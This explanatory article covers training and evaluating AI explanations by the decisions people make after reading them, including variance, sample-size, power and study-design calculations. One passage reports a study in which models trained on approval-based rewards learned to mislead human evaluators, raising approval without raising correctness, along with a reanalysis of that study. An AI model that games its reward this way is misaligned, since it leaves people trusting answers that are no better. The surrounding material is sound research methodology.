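# Rewarding explanations by human decision outcomes: noise, sample size and cost

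## Judging an explanation by the decision it leads to

AI systems that advise people often give reasons for their advice. One way to judge an explanation is to show it to someone who has a decision to make, then check the decision against the right answer. By this measure, an explanation is good if the people who read it tend to decide correctly. A developer can also use this check as a training signal, rewarding a model for explanations that lead people to correct decisions. The results are noisy, however, because each decision is recorded only as right or wrong, and which it is depends mostly on things other than the explanation.

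The website that Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built for *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* is a convenient running example. A visitor sees a short social-media post, such as one where a recent biology graduate asks whether to apply for research jobs that want one to three years of experience. Below the post is a box titled "Explanation Hint", with text written by a language model. The hint lists features to look for, such as first-person pronouns or a chatty opening like "Hello all!", but gives no verdict, so the visitor has to work out whether the features point to a person or a machine. The visitor then clicks "Human-written" or "AI-written", submits, and learns the answer.

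The post is a *case*, a decision problem with a known correct answer. The visitor is the *recipient* and the hint is the *explanation*. The *decision outcome* is 1 if the recipient decided correctly and 0 if not. *Recipient accuracy* is the share of correct decisions among recipients who saw a given explanation, or explanations from a given source. The *explanation policy* is the model being trained to write the explanations.

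### The objective

Write $x$ for what the recipient sees of the case, $y$ for the correct answer, $e$ for the explanation and $a$ for the recipient's decision. People differ, so the same post and hint will produce different clicks. Let $P_H(a \mid x, e)$ be the share of the recipient population that would choose $a$. Recipient accuracy for one explanation of one case is then

$$p(x,e) = P_H(a = y \mid x, e).$$

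An explanation policy $\pi$ writes an explanation for each case it meets. In the formulation of Shu and colleagues, a good policy is one that makes the following quantity large:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P_H(\cdot\mid x,e)}\big[\mathbf{1}[a=y]\big].$$

The bracket on the right is the decision outcome. The three averages are over recipients, the explanations the policy might write, and the cases in some collection $D$, so $J$ is the expected share of correct decisions. $J$ can't be calculated from the text of the explanations, because $P_H$ describes people. It has to be measured by watching them decide.

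The simplest score counts right and wrong decisions, treating false positives and false negatives alike. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, allow any score that depends on the decision and the truth. For example, when a physician decides whether to do a biopsy, an unnecessary procedure and a missed disease may not be equally harmful. They also prove that an ideal reasoner who already had the case and the AI's prediction would gain nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it contains no additional information. Explanations help only because real readers fail to extract all the information in front of them, which is why the objective includes people.

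Guo and colleagues call the difference in people's performance with and without an explanation its *behavioral value*, and they estimated it for two earlier experiments. When people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, highlighting the words that mattered to a classifier raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, no type of explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 points in either direction. Researchers studying explanations should expect to look for effects of a few points.

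### Why not just ask people?

The usual alternative is a *preference rating*, in which a rater picks the better of two explanations or scores a single one, with no decision to check the judgment against. But people can like an explanation that does not help them decide, so someone who wants better decisions has a reason to measure decisions.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people choose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing Social Security, the public pension. During practice, one group got informative explanations (that someone with a long lifespan should file later for larger monthly payments), another got empty ones (roughly, that filing at 70 pays the most in the long run), and a third got none. In a later test without help, the group with informative explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05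 for the group with empty ones and 2.87 for the group with none. The two groups that got explanations rated their satisfaction with the agent that supplied them within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. The advantage of informative explanations over none is less certain, because it was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned but not for the size of their errors.

Ratings and outcomes sometimes agree. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations by a language model had both the best ratings and the best accuracy on questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. People who saw these explanations were 72.5% accurate, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), people were most satisfied with rule-based explanations,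 but counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the prediction, improved performance more. A developer who has only ratings cannot tell whether they agree with outcomes.

### The noise in a yes-or-no outcome

Outcomes have a price of their own, which is noise. The *variance* of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. A decision outcome equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $p$ and its variance is

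$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

At 60% accuracy, the variance of a single outcome, $p(1-p)$, is 0.24, so the standard deviation is 0.49. Variance peaks at $p = 0.5$ and falls slowly on either side (it is still 0.21 at 70%), so tasks that people find hard are also close to the noisiest possible. A helpful explanation might shift $p$ by 0.05, which is about a tenth of the standard deviation.

Averaging shrinks the scatter. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one, and for $n$ independent decisions it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Halving it takes four times as many decisions. For the difference between two explanations with separate recipients, the two variances add:

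$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

By convention, researchers call a difference significant when it exceeds about two standard errors. The simple formula for the standard error assumes independent decisions, but several decisions by one person or about one case are usually not independent. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, cites work in which accounting for repeated samples of the same item made standard errors more than three times as large.

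In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates AI answers, half of them wrong, to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam and asked whether each answer was correct. For each type of explanation, 25 people judged eight problems each, giving about 200 judgments. Participants said that one-sided arguments for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the model's raw reasoning traces, the text it produces before answering. Their accuracy was slightly lower with the arguments, at 58.3%, than with the traces, at 60.4%. By the formula above, the gap in ratings is about six standard errors and the gap in accuracy is less than half of one, so the experiment clearly separates the two types by rating but can't show which helped people judge the answers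 more accurately.

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if one exists. It rises with the size of the difference and the number of decisions, and falls with the variance. A study with low power will probably find "no significant difference" whether or not the explanation works, so that result is nearly uninformative. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises researchers who test language models to calculate power to check whether a test can answer their question. The same advice applies to studies of human decisions.

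### Rewards and reward models

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by scoring what it produces. The explanation policy writes explanations, each gets a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward explanations more likely and low-reward ones less likely. An *outcome reward* is computed from decision outcomes. The simplest outcome reward is the outcome itself, 1 or 0.

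Training needs far more rewards than people can easily provide, so developers usually fit a *reward model*, a second model that learns from recorded human judgments and then does the scoring. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard method for preference ratings, in which annotators choose between two answers and their choices are assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each answer a score $s$ and sets the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 at $1/(1+\exp(s_2 - s_1))$. When rewards come from decision outcomes, the counterpart is a *decision predictor*, which estimates how recipients will decide when they see a new explanation.

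A reward model can only reward what it can check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training against rewards meant to stand in for human judgment raised evaluators' approval of a model's answers by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code. They found that in the question-answering experiments the reward model never received the story the questions were about, and the model being trained received only a short fragment of it. When they reran one of the settings with the full stories and a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but they did not repeat the human part of the study. The original result is therefore poor evidence about training on approval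 in general, though it does show what happens when a reward model can judge answers only by their plausibility.

### Ranking explanations and ranking policies

Finding out which of two hints works better for the biology graduate's post requires a very different amount of data from finding out which of two models writes better hints for posts in general.

Ranking two explanations of one post means comparing $p(x,e_1)$ with $p(x,e_2)$ while $x$ stays fixed. Every decision has to be about that post, and each has to come from a new person, since someone who has learned the answer can no longer give a useful decision about it. The result applies only to that post, so a developer who wants the better explanation for each of a thousand posts has to collect a full set of decisions a thousand times.

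Ranking two policies means comparing $J(\pi_1)$ with $J(\pi_2)$, and here every decision can be about a different post. The experimenter never finds out how good any particular hint was and has no need to. If each decision pairs a fresh case with a fresh recipient, the outcome is again a yes-or-no variable, now with variance

$$J(1-J) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where $p$ is short for $p(x,e)$. The left-hand side already includes the variation between cases, so spreading decisions over many posts brings no extra penalty.

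The two rankings can also disagree. Suppose one policy's hints bring recipients to 70% accuracy on posts about work and 50% on posts about relationships, while another policy's hints do the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of post, both policies score 60%, even though one policy's hint beats the other's by 20 points on every post. Reinforcement learning falls between the two kinds of comparison, because it rewards single explanations of single cases but is used to produce a policy that does well on average.

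Palod and colleagues combined the two designs. They gave each participant eight problems. Four were the same for everybody, which kept difficulty constant across types of explanation. The other four were chosen at random from the full set, so that the findings would not depend on only a few problems.

### How little one outcome reveals

A good hint might bring recipients to 65% accuracy and a poor one to 55%. If a given hint is equally likely to be either, one correct decision raises the probability that it is good from 50% to 54%, and one wrong decision lowers it to 44%.

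Luck is part of the reason, because a recipient who has no idea which of two buttons is right will still pick correctly half the time. If recipients either know the answer or guess at random, 60% accuracy means that 20 in every 100 know and 80 guess, so 40 of the 60 correct decisions are lucky guesses.

Other correct decisions come from readers who needed no hint. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to tell human articles from AI ones without assistance. Four annotators who did not use language models for writing were right about 52% of the time, while five who often did were right about 95% of the time. That gap of more than 40 points is several times the largest effect of an explanation in the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues. Any hint shown to those five would have looked excellent if judged by their decisions.

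In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned above a threshold or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation, which ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. Accuracy differed clearly between the two tasks, partly because the AI did worse at predicting whether students passed. The kind of explanation made no detectable difference to accuracy.

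How hard a case is depends on who reads it. One of the five skilled annotators in the study by Russell and colleagues caught 93% of the AI articles from GPT-4o with a round of paraphrasing, but 17% of those from o1-Pro, a newer model.

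## How many decisions it takes to compare and rank explanations

The number of decisions a comparison needs depends on how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the explanations. Write $Y$ for a single decision outcome and divide it into parts:

$$Y = \mu + E + R + C + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is average accuracy, and $E$ is the amount by which this explanation raises or lowers the chance of a correct decision. $R$ and $C$ are the corresponding amounts for the recipient and the case. $\varepsilon$ is everything else, including guesses, lapses of attention, and interactions such as an explanation that helps one recipient and confuses another. If an experimenter pairs explanations, recipients and cases at random, the variances of $E$, $R$, $C$ and $\varepsilon$ add up to the variance of $Y$, which is 0.24 when average accuracy is 60%.

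Suppose the standard deviation is 5 percentage points across explanations, 10 across recipients and 15 across cases. The total then divides as follows.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 5 points | 0.0025 | 1.0% |
| Recipient | 10 points | 0.0100 | 4.2% |
| Case | 15 points | 0.0225 | 9.4% |
| Everything else | 45 points | 0.2050 | 85.4% |

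Explanations account for about 1% of the variance. The choice of explanation could still matter a good deal, since a standard deviation of 5 points puts most explanations between 50% and 70% accuracy. But one decision gives almost no information about where in that range an explanation falls.

Real cases can easily differ this much. Before any training on decision outcomes, visitors to Shu and colleagues' website judged 61.2% of the human-written texts correctly but only 41.2% of the AI-written ones. Half the texts were of each kind, so this difference alone adds 0.01 to the variance, four times what explanations contribute in the table.

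### Scoring a single explanation

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. If the score of an explanation is the average of $n$ decisions, the Spearman–Brown formula gives its reliability as

$$R_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the reliability of one decision, here $0.0025/0.24 \approx 0.0104$. Researchers often treat 0.8 as good reliability. Solving for $n$ gives $n = 4(1-\rho)/\rho = 380$ decisions per explanation.

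With 380 decisions per explanation, we would rank two randomly chosen explanations correctly about 85% of the time, assuming that their true accuracies follow a bell curve. With 100 decisions each, we would be right about 75% of the time. Shu and colleagues collected an average of 3.9 decisions for each pairing of a text with a hint, which would give the right order about 56% of the time, only slightly better than chance. They didn't need to rank individual hints, because they used the decisions to fit a decision predictor, which can combine information across texts.

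The number of decisions needed depends heavily on how much the explanations are assumed to differ. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 90 decisions per explanation if the standard deviation between explanations were 10 points, and about 2,400 if it were 2 points.

When all the explanations concern one case, the 380 decisions have to come from 380 different people, because a person can judge a case afresh only once. Using one case doesn't reduce the number of decisions needed, because an outcome that averages 60% still has a variance of 0.24. Shu and colleagues gathered 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people on 2,712 texts. At 380 decisions per hint and two hints per text, that many decisions would have covered 28 texts.

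### Telling two explanations apart

A set of scores can be reliable overall and still not show which explanation is better in most pairs. In the example, with 380 decisions per explanation, only about 38% of randomly chosen pairs would differ by a statistically significant amount. Comparing two particular explanations requires a calculation based on the gap between them.

By the usual two-sided 5% standard, a difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Measured differences scatter around the true one, so a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass the test only half the time. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of decisions per explanation gives

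$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The table applies this formula to an explanation with 60% recipient accuracy and a better competitor.

| Accuracy of the better explanation | Gap | Decisions per explanation | Decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 80 | 160 |
| 70% | 10 points | 350 | 700 |
| 65% | 5 points | 1,470 | 2,940 |
| 62% | 2 points | 9,300 | 18,700 |
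| 61% | 1 point | 37,500 | 75,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. When comparing two hints about the same post, each decision in the table must come from a different person. Establishing a 5-point gap on one post would therefore take about 2,940 people, more than Shu and colleagues attracted to their website in four months.

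This is the standard for establishing that a difference exists. A developer who only has to choose between two hints can manage with fewer decisions. If the true accuracies are 65% and 60%, the better hint scores higher about 77% of the time after 100 decisions per hint, and about 91% of the time after 350. Choosing the wrong hint lowers accuracy by 5 points. A developer who makes many such choices may reasonably prefer to base each one on limited evidence, as long as nobody reports the results as established.

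### When one person makes several decisions

Comparing two explanation policies takes fewer people, because each person can judge many cases. But decisions by the same person resemble one another. Someone who is good at spotting AI text will often be right whichever policy produced the hints, so a group that happens to contain several such people will score well.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between people. It is 0.042 in the first table. If each person makes $m$ decisions and sees explanations from only one of the policies, the number of decisions required rises by a factor called the *design effect*:

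$$1 + (m-1)\times\text{intraclass correlation}.$$

With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.042 between one person's decisions, the design effect is 1.8. The 1,470 decisions needed per policy for a 5-point gap therefore become about 2,630, or 132 people per policy. Asking each person for more decisions helps less and less, because one person's decisions can never be worth more than about 24 independent ones (one divided by the correlation). Letting each person see explanations from both policies avoids much of the increase in sample size, because a skilled person then raises both averages.

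*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the design effect can be. In its experiment, 200 people saw charts of wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a highlight over the part of each curve that supposedly drove the AI's choice. In one group, the highlight covered exactly the part that mattered. In the others, it overlapped that part by 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, each person predicted the AI's classification of 20 new curves. Average accuracy was 69.0% with exact highlights, and 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% with 85%, 70% and 55% overlap.

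If everyone in the group with fully correct highlights had had the same 69% chance of being right, the standard deviation of their individual scores would have been about 10 points, but it was 23.7. Squaring the ratio of actual to expected gives a design effect of about 5.3, so 20 decisions by one person were worth about four independent ones. In the group with 55% overlap, the design effect was only about 1.25, and 20 decisions were worth 16. Scores varied more with fully correct highlights because these enabled some people to work out the rule and score highly while others stayed near chance, as Baer and colleagues noticed in the distribution of scores. With poor highlights, almost everyone was close to guessing. If other explanations work like this, the design effect will be largest where an explanation helps, and a pilot study with weak explanations will underestimate it.

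Ignoring the design effect can change a conclusion. The 6.6-point gap between the groups with 100% and 85% overlap is 3.1 standard errors if all 2,040 predictions are treated as independent, which would be strong evidence of a difference. The gap is only 1.6 standard errors when the unit of analysis is the person, and Baer and colleagues reported the comparison as inconclusive.

They had planned for 50 people per group, which they calculated would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 8.6 points. They assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 points between people's scores and a one-sided test, which can detect only a drop in accuracy. Under the two-sided standard used in the table, the detectable gap would be 9.7 points. With the spread they later observed, detecting a gap of 6.6 points by that standard would take about 160 people per group.

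Some researchers plan their sample size by counting decisions, ignoring the correlation between decisions made by the same person. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to guess the ages of faces with help from a model. They calculated that 546 guesses per group would be enough to detect a one-year difference in average error, collected about 828 from roughly 83 people per group, and estimated their power at 93%. With 10 guesses per person and an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.1, which is not a figure they published, power would fall to about 71%. Their analysis did allow for differences between people and images, so ignoring the correlation at the planning stage affects the planned power but not the validity of the results. Adding explanations to the model's predictions did not significantly change accuracy.

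### How much explanations usually change accuracy

The number of decisions a comparison takes depends mostly on which row of the table applies. The best available guide is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which pools experiments where people made right-or-wrong decisions. In one set of comparisons, all 7,706 participants saw an AI prediction and some also saw an explanation of it.

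Haag measured effects using *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual people's scores, slightly adjusted for small samples. By convention, a $g$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, and *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) uses the same scale. Explanations raised accuracy by a $g$ of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

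If people's scores vary as much as they did in the four groups of Baer and colleagues, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations is between 1 and 2 percentage points, which is at the bottom of the table. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 1,940 people per group, each making a full set of decisions.

Even this may be too optimistic. When Haag graded the studies by their risk of bias, for example from unclear randomization or dropped participants, those with the highest risk had the largest effects, with a $g$ of 0.28. Studies with a low risk averaged 0.05, which was not significantly different from zero. A study would need about 6,300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05.

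Haag also compared people given an AI prediction and an explanation with people given no help, and found a much larger effect of 0.52. A study can detect an effect of that size with about 60 people per group. But most of that gain probably comes from the prediction, so the effect is a poor estimate of what explanations contribute.

The gap between two explanations will often be smaller than the gap between an explanation and none. Suppose people are right 50% of the time without help, 60% with one explanation and 63% with another. A study needs about 380 decisions per group to establish that the first explanation helps, but about 4,100 to establish that the second is better than the first. Haag found no significant difference between the main types of explanation, which are importance scores for each input, similar examples and counterfactuals.

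Explanations trained on decision outcomes may improve decisions more than those in the meta-analysis, which mostly came from general-purpose methods that nobody had tuned for that purpose and accompanied a prediction that people could follow. Shu and colleagues' hints contain no verdict to follow. Recipients of the trained hints reached 63.7% accuracy, 8 to 12 points higher than with hints from other training methods. Detecting an 8-point gap takes about 590 decisions per policy, before accounting for the design effect.

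That gap comes from one experiment on one task, though, and it is between whole training methods. Two versions of the same policy, a few rounds of training apart, will probably differ by much less. A developer comparing successive versions should plan for a gap of 2 to 5 points, which requires thousands of decisions per version.

### What researchers have planned for

Most researchers have not reported any such calculation. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies of AI explanations, published between 2012 and 2022. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 (88.1%) reported no power analysis. Of all 220 papers, 194 gave no justification for their sample size, not even a looser one such as a limited budget or the sample sizes of earlier studies. The 26 papers that gave one tended to have larger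 samples.

Researchers may have done a calculation without reporting it, but Peters and Carman doubt that many would leave out something that strengthens a paper. They also found that 150 of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general, and 127 of those gave no reason for their sample size.

The sample sizes researchers have calculated for comparing explanations vary widely by task. *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) presents software for running user studies of explanations and a trial of it with 371 people, who made 20 decisions each. Some judged loan applicants from the German Credit dataset, and others used the RCDV dataset to predict whether released prisoners would reoffend. For each dataset there were six groups. One saw only the facts of the case, one also saw an AI prediction, and four saw a prediction with an explanation from one of four methods. From the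 results, Ma and colleagues calculated that an 80% chance of detecting that the six groups' accuracies were not all equal would require a sample of 154 for German Credit and 22,395 for RCDV.

Ma and colleagues don't make clear whether these two numbers count participants or decisions. They introduce power analysis as a way to find the number of participants, but label the results only "sample size". Their published accuracies don't reproduce either number. If each decision counts as one observation, those accuracies imply a total of about 330 decisions for German Credit and 8,200 for RCDV across all six groups. Counting participants would give smaller numbers, because a person's average over 20 decisions varies less than a single decision. The two published numbers are therefore reliable only as a sign that RCDV needs far more data than German Credit.

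The sample size calculated for RCDV may also be based on differences that were only noise. The six groups' accuracies ranged from 52.8% to 58.0%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Each group made about 600 decisions, so chance alone would produce about that much spread even if all six had the same true accuracy. On German Credit, accuracy ranged from 49.7% with no AI help to 75.8% with one of the explanation methods, far more than chance would produce. A small pilot study can thus reveal large effects, but it can't distinguish an effect of 2 points from none, so a sample size computed from its results is uncertain too.

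A study can also have enough statistical power to answer one question but not another. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked people to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or photographs of birds as one of two species of sparrow. One group worked unaided and a second saw an AI's label. A third also saw the features the AI had detected, such as a striped chest, and a fourth could correct those features and see how the label changed.

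Bogani and colleagues chose their sample size by simulation, which can account for differences between people and between items. They planned for 340 people, 85 per group, making 10 decisions each. This gave them 82% power to detect an interaction, meaning that the benefit of each kind of help depends on the item's true class and on whether the AI was right.

The sample was too small to show whether explanations improve on the label alone. On emails, accuracy was 81% with the label alone and 83% with either kind of explanation. On birds, it was 79% with the label alone and 82% or 83% with explanations. None of these gaps was significant, and the results fit a modest benefit about as well as no benefit. By the formula above, confirming the 2-point gap would take about 5,800 decisions per group and confirming the 4-point gap about 1,500, before any design effect. Each group made about 900.

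A study also has to recruit more people than it needs in its final sample. In the bird study, Bogani and colleagues recruited 551 people and kept 342. Most of the others had failed attention checks.

The null result of Marusich and colleagues also calls for caution. Their 320 participants formed eight groups of 40, so each kind of explanation had 80 people across the two tasks. Comparing two kinds of explanation therefore gives 80% power only for a $g$ of about 0.44 or more, roughly five times the average effect in Haag's meta-analysis. Their data are evidence against a large effect of persuasive wording on accuracy, but the study was too small to reliably detect an effect of average size.

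Finding out when an explanation helps takes even more decisions. Suppose a researcher asks whether explanations help more when the AI is wrong than when it is right. The researcher then has to compare two gaps, each measured on half of the decisions. Halving the data doubles the variance of each gap, and subtracting one gap from the other doubles it again, so the study needs about four times as many decisions as it would to find an overall effect of the same size.

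In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people made a decision after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the prediction was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was right. The ratio between these two changes, measured in odds of being right, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.86. This interval is so wide that the effect of explanations could depend strongly on whether the AI is correct, in either direction, or not at all.

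### Exaggerated and reversed results

When a study with low power finds a significant difference, the result is likely to be misleading. Suppose two types of explanation truly give 60% and 62% accuracy, and a researcher collects 200 decisions on each, about as many as Palod and colleagues had for each type in their experiment with exam problems. The standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, so the study has about a 7% chance of a significant result, little more than the 5% it would have if the two types were equally good.

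A measured gap is significant only if it is at least 9.6 points, almost five times the true gap. Significant gaps average about 11.6 points in size, and about one in eight point the wrong way, making the worse type of explanation appear significantly better. If journals and developers focus mainly on significant results, they will mainly see these exaggerated and sometimes reversed gaps.

With 9,300 decisions on each type, the same comparison would reach significance 80% of the time. Significant gaps would average only slightly above 2 points, and significant results in the wrong direction would be extremely rare.

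### Ranking many explanations

Ten explanations make 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and a researcher tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is about 60%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 45 tests, a difference has to exceed 3.26 standard errors. The number of decisions needed to establish a 5-point gap rises from 1,470 per explanation to about 3,150, or 31,500 for all ten. Methods that assign more recipients to the leading explanations as results come in can reduce that total.

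Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a result substantially. In Bogani and colleagues' bird study, people who saw the AI's label were right 79% of the time, and people without help were right 73% of the time. The probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance was 0.085 before correction and 0.51 after correcting for the six possible comparisons among four groups.

Choosing among analyses carries the same danger as choosing among explanations. About a third of the people who could correct the AI's features never did so. When Bogani and colleagues removed them from the bird data, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, and its advantage over the label alone became significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.049. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who use an optional feature may be more motivated, but point out that the same exclusion made no difference in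 the email study. The 86% result is best treated as a reason to run another experiment.

A researcher who picks the top scorer without running any statistical tests will still overestimate how good it is. If ten explanations all have a true accuracy of 60% and each is scored on 100 decisions, the standard error of each score is 4.9 points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 67.5%, which is 7.5 points too high purely by chance.

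When the explanations differ in true accuracy, the winner's score reflects both its accuracy and luck. Suppose true accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the first example. After 100 decisions each, the highest scorer of ten explanations will have an average score of about 70.7% and an average true accuracy of about 65.5%. Picking it is still worthwhile because it beats an average explanation by about 5.5 points, although its score suggests a lead of about 10.7 points. With 380 decisions each, the winner's score averages 68.6% and its true accuracy averages 66.9%.

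The inflation grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of decisions on each. A developer who spreads a fixed number of decisions over more candidates will therefore report higher winning scores, but part of the increase will be inflation. Testing the winner again on new recipients removes this bias, because their decisions played no part in selecting the winner. In the example with 100 decisions each, the new score would average 65.5%.

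## Study designs and adjustments that reduce the noise

When each recipient makes 20 decisions and sees hints from only one of two explanation policies, establishing a 5-point gap between the policies takes about 264 people. Better designs can roughly halve that number by removing the noise caused by differences between people and between cases. They can't do much more, because in the example used so far those differences make up only about 14% of the variance in a single outcome, and most of the rest is chance. Cutting the number further requires more information from each decision or from other sources.

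### The same cases and the same people

If two policies write hints for different posts, one of them may get easier posts by luck. With 50 posts per policy and a standard deviation of 15 points between posts, this alone gives the measured gap between the policies a standard error of 3 points, however many people judge each post. Using the same 50 posts for both policies removes this source of error. The gap still varies from post to post, since each policy may write the better hint for some posts.

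Each person can also see hints from both policies, on different posts. In a counterbalanced design, half the people see policy A's hints on one set of posts and policy B's on another, and the other half see the reverse. If the gap between the policies is about the same for every person and post, differences in people's skill cancel out and the study needs about 127 people instead of 264.

Data on translation quality support the idea. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. They then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They scored each study design by the chance that every significant difference between systems in one study would point the same way in a repeat.

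For English–German, having one translator rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled that chance, compared with assigning outputs to translators at random. Giving each translator equal numbers of outputs from every system, but from different documents, also helped a lot, though usually less. Studies of decision outcomes can only use the second arrangement, because a recipient who has judged a post once already has a view of it.

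The usual way to analyze such data is a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that gives every person and every case its own baseline. For person $i$ and case $j$, it is

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{P(Y_{ij}=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_{ij} + u_i + v_j,$$

where $T_{ij}$ is 1 if the hint came from policy B and 0 if it came from policy A. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ stand for the person's skill and the case's easiness, and the model assumes that each follows a bell curve. The effect of the policy is $\beta_1$. This model copes well with people who quit early or skip cases, but in the form above it assumes that policy B helps everyone equally on every case. If the benefit varies, the researcher should let $\beta_1$ vary by person and case too, or the standard error will come out too small.

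People who see hints from both policies may learn something from one policy's hints and use it when the other policy wrote the hint. This *carry-over* is likely with explanations. In the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, informative explanations during practice were followed by better decisions in a later test without help. Someone who learns from a hint to look for chatty openings will look for them on the next post too, whichever policy wrote its hint.

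If half of a policy's 5-point advantage persists in this way, people who see the better policy first will show a gap of only 2.5 points, while people who see it second will show the full 5. Detecting the average gap of 3.75 points takes 1.8 times as many people as detecting a 5-point gap, so the study needs about 226 people, nearly as many as the original 264. It also underestimates the gap. Analyzing only the decisions people made before switching policies avoids this bias but gives up the comparison within each person.

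Practice can also change which explanation is best. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) studied players of Quizbowl, a trivia game in which clues appear word by word and players compete to answer early. An AI suggested answers, and software learned which explanations to show alongside them. The software favored a list of the AI's alternative guesses at first, and settled on highlighting the important words in the question only after about 60 questions. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that the list was easier to interpret and that players needed time to get used to the other explanations, although the software was still learning too. A study with 20 decisions per person may therefore favor explanations that are easy to pick up over ones that work better after practice.

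### Adjusting for skill and difficulty

If each person can see only one policy, for instance because carry-over would be too strong, the researcher can still measure skill beforehand and correct for it with a regression. If the earlier measure explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in people's average scores, the number of people needed falls by that share.

In the running example, a person's average over 20 decisions has a variance of $0.01 + 0.23/20 = 0.0215$, and skill accounts for 47% of it. Adjusting for a perfect measure of skill would therefore cut the study from 264 people to about 141. A pretest of ten unaided decisions reflects luck more than skill, so it explains only 14% of the variance in the 20-decision average and cuts the study to 227 people. Adding those ten decisions to the main study instead would cut it to 217, so the pretest is a slightly less efficient use of them here.

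A pretest is most useful on tasks where some people have a skill that others lack. Among the annotators that Russell and colleagues tested, some were right about 52% of the time and others about 95%. If half the recipients were of each type, a ten-decision pretest would cut the number of people needed by about 65%, while having each person make ten more decisions in the main study would cut it by only 5%. Records of people's earlier decisions are useful on any task, because they cost nothing to collect.

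Subtracting each person's full pretest score from their main score would raise the number of people needed in the running example by 60%, because it adds the luck in the pretest to the luck in the main study. A regression subtracts only about 0.3 of the pretest score, since only that share of the differences in pretest scores reflects skill.

A researcher can also adjust for each post's difficulty, measured by how often people judge it correctly without a hint, but this adds little if both policies write hints for the same posts. Any measure used for adjustment has to be taken before the person sees the hint. Reading time and confidence after the hint are partly effects of it, so adjusting for them would remove some of the effect under study.

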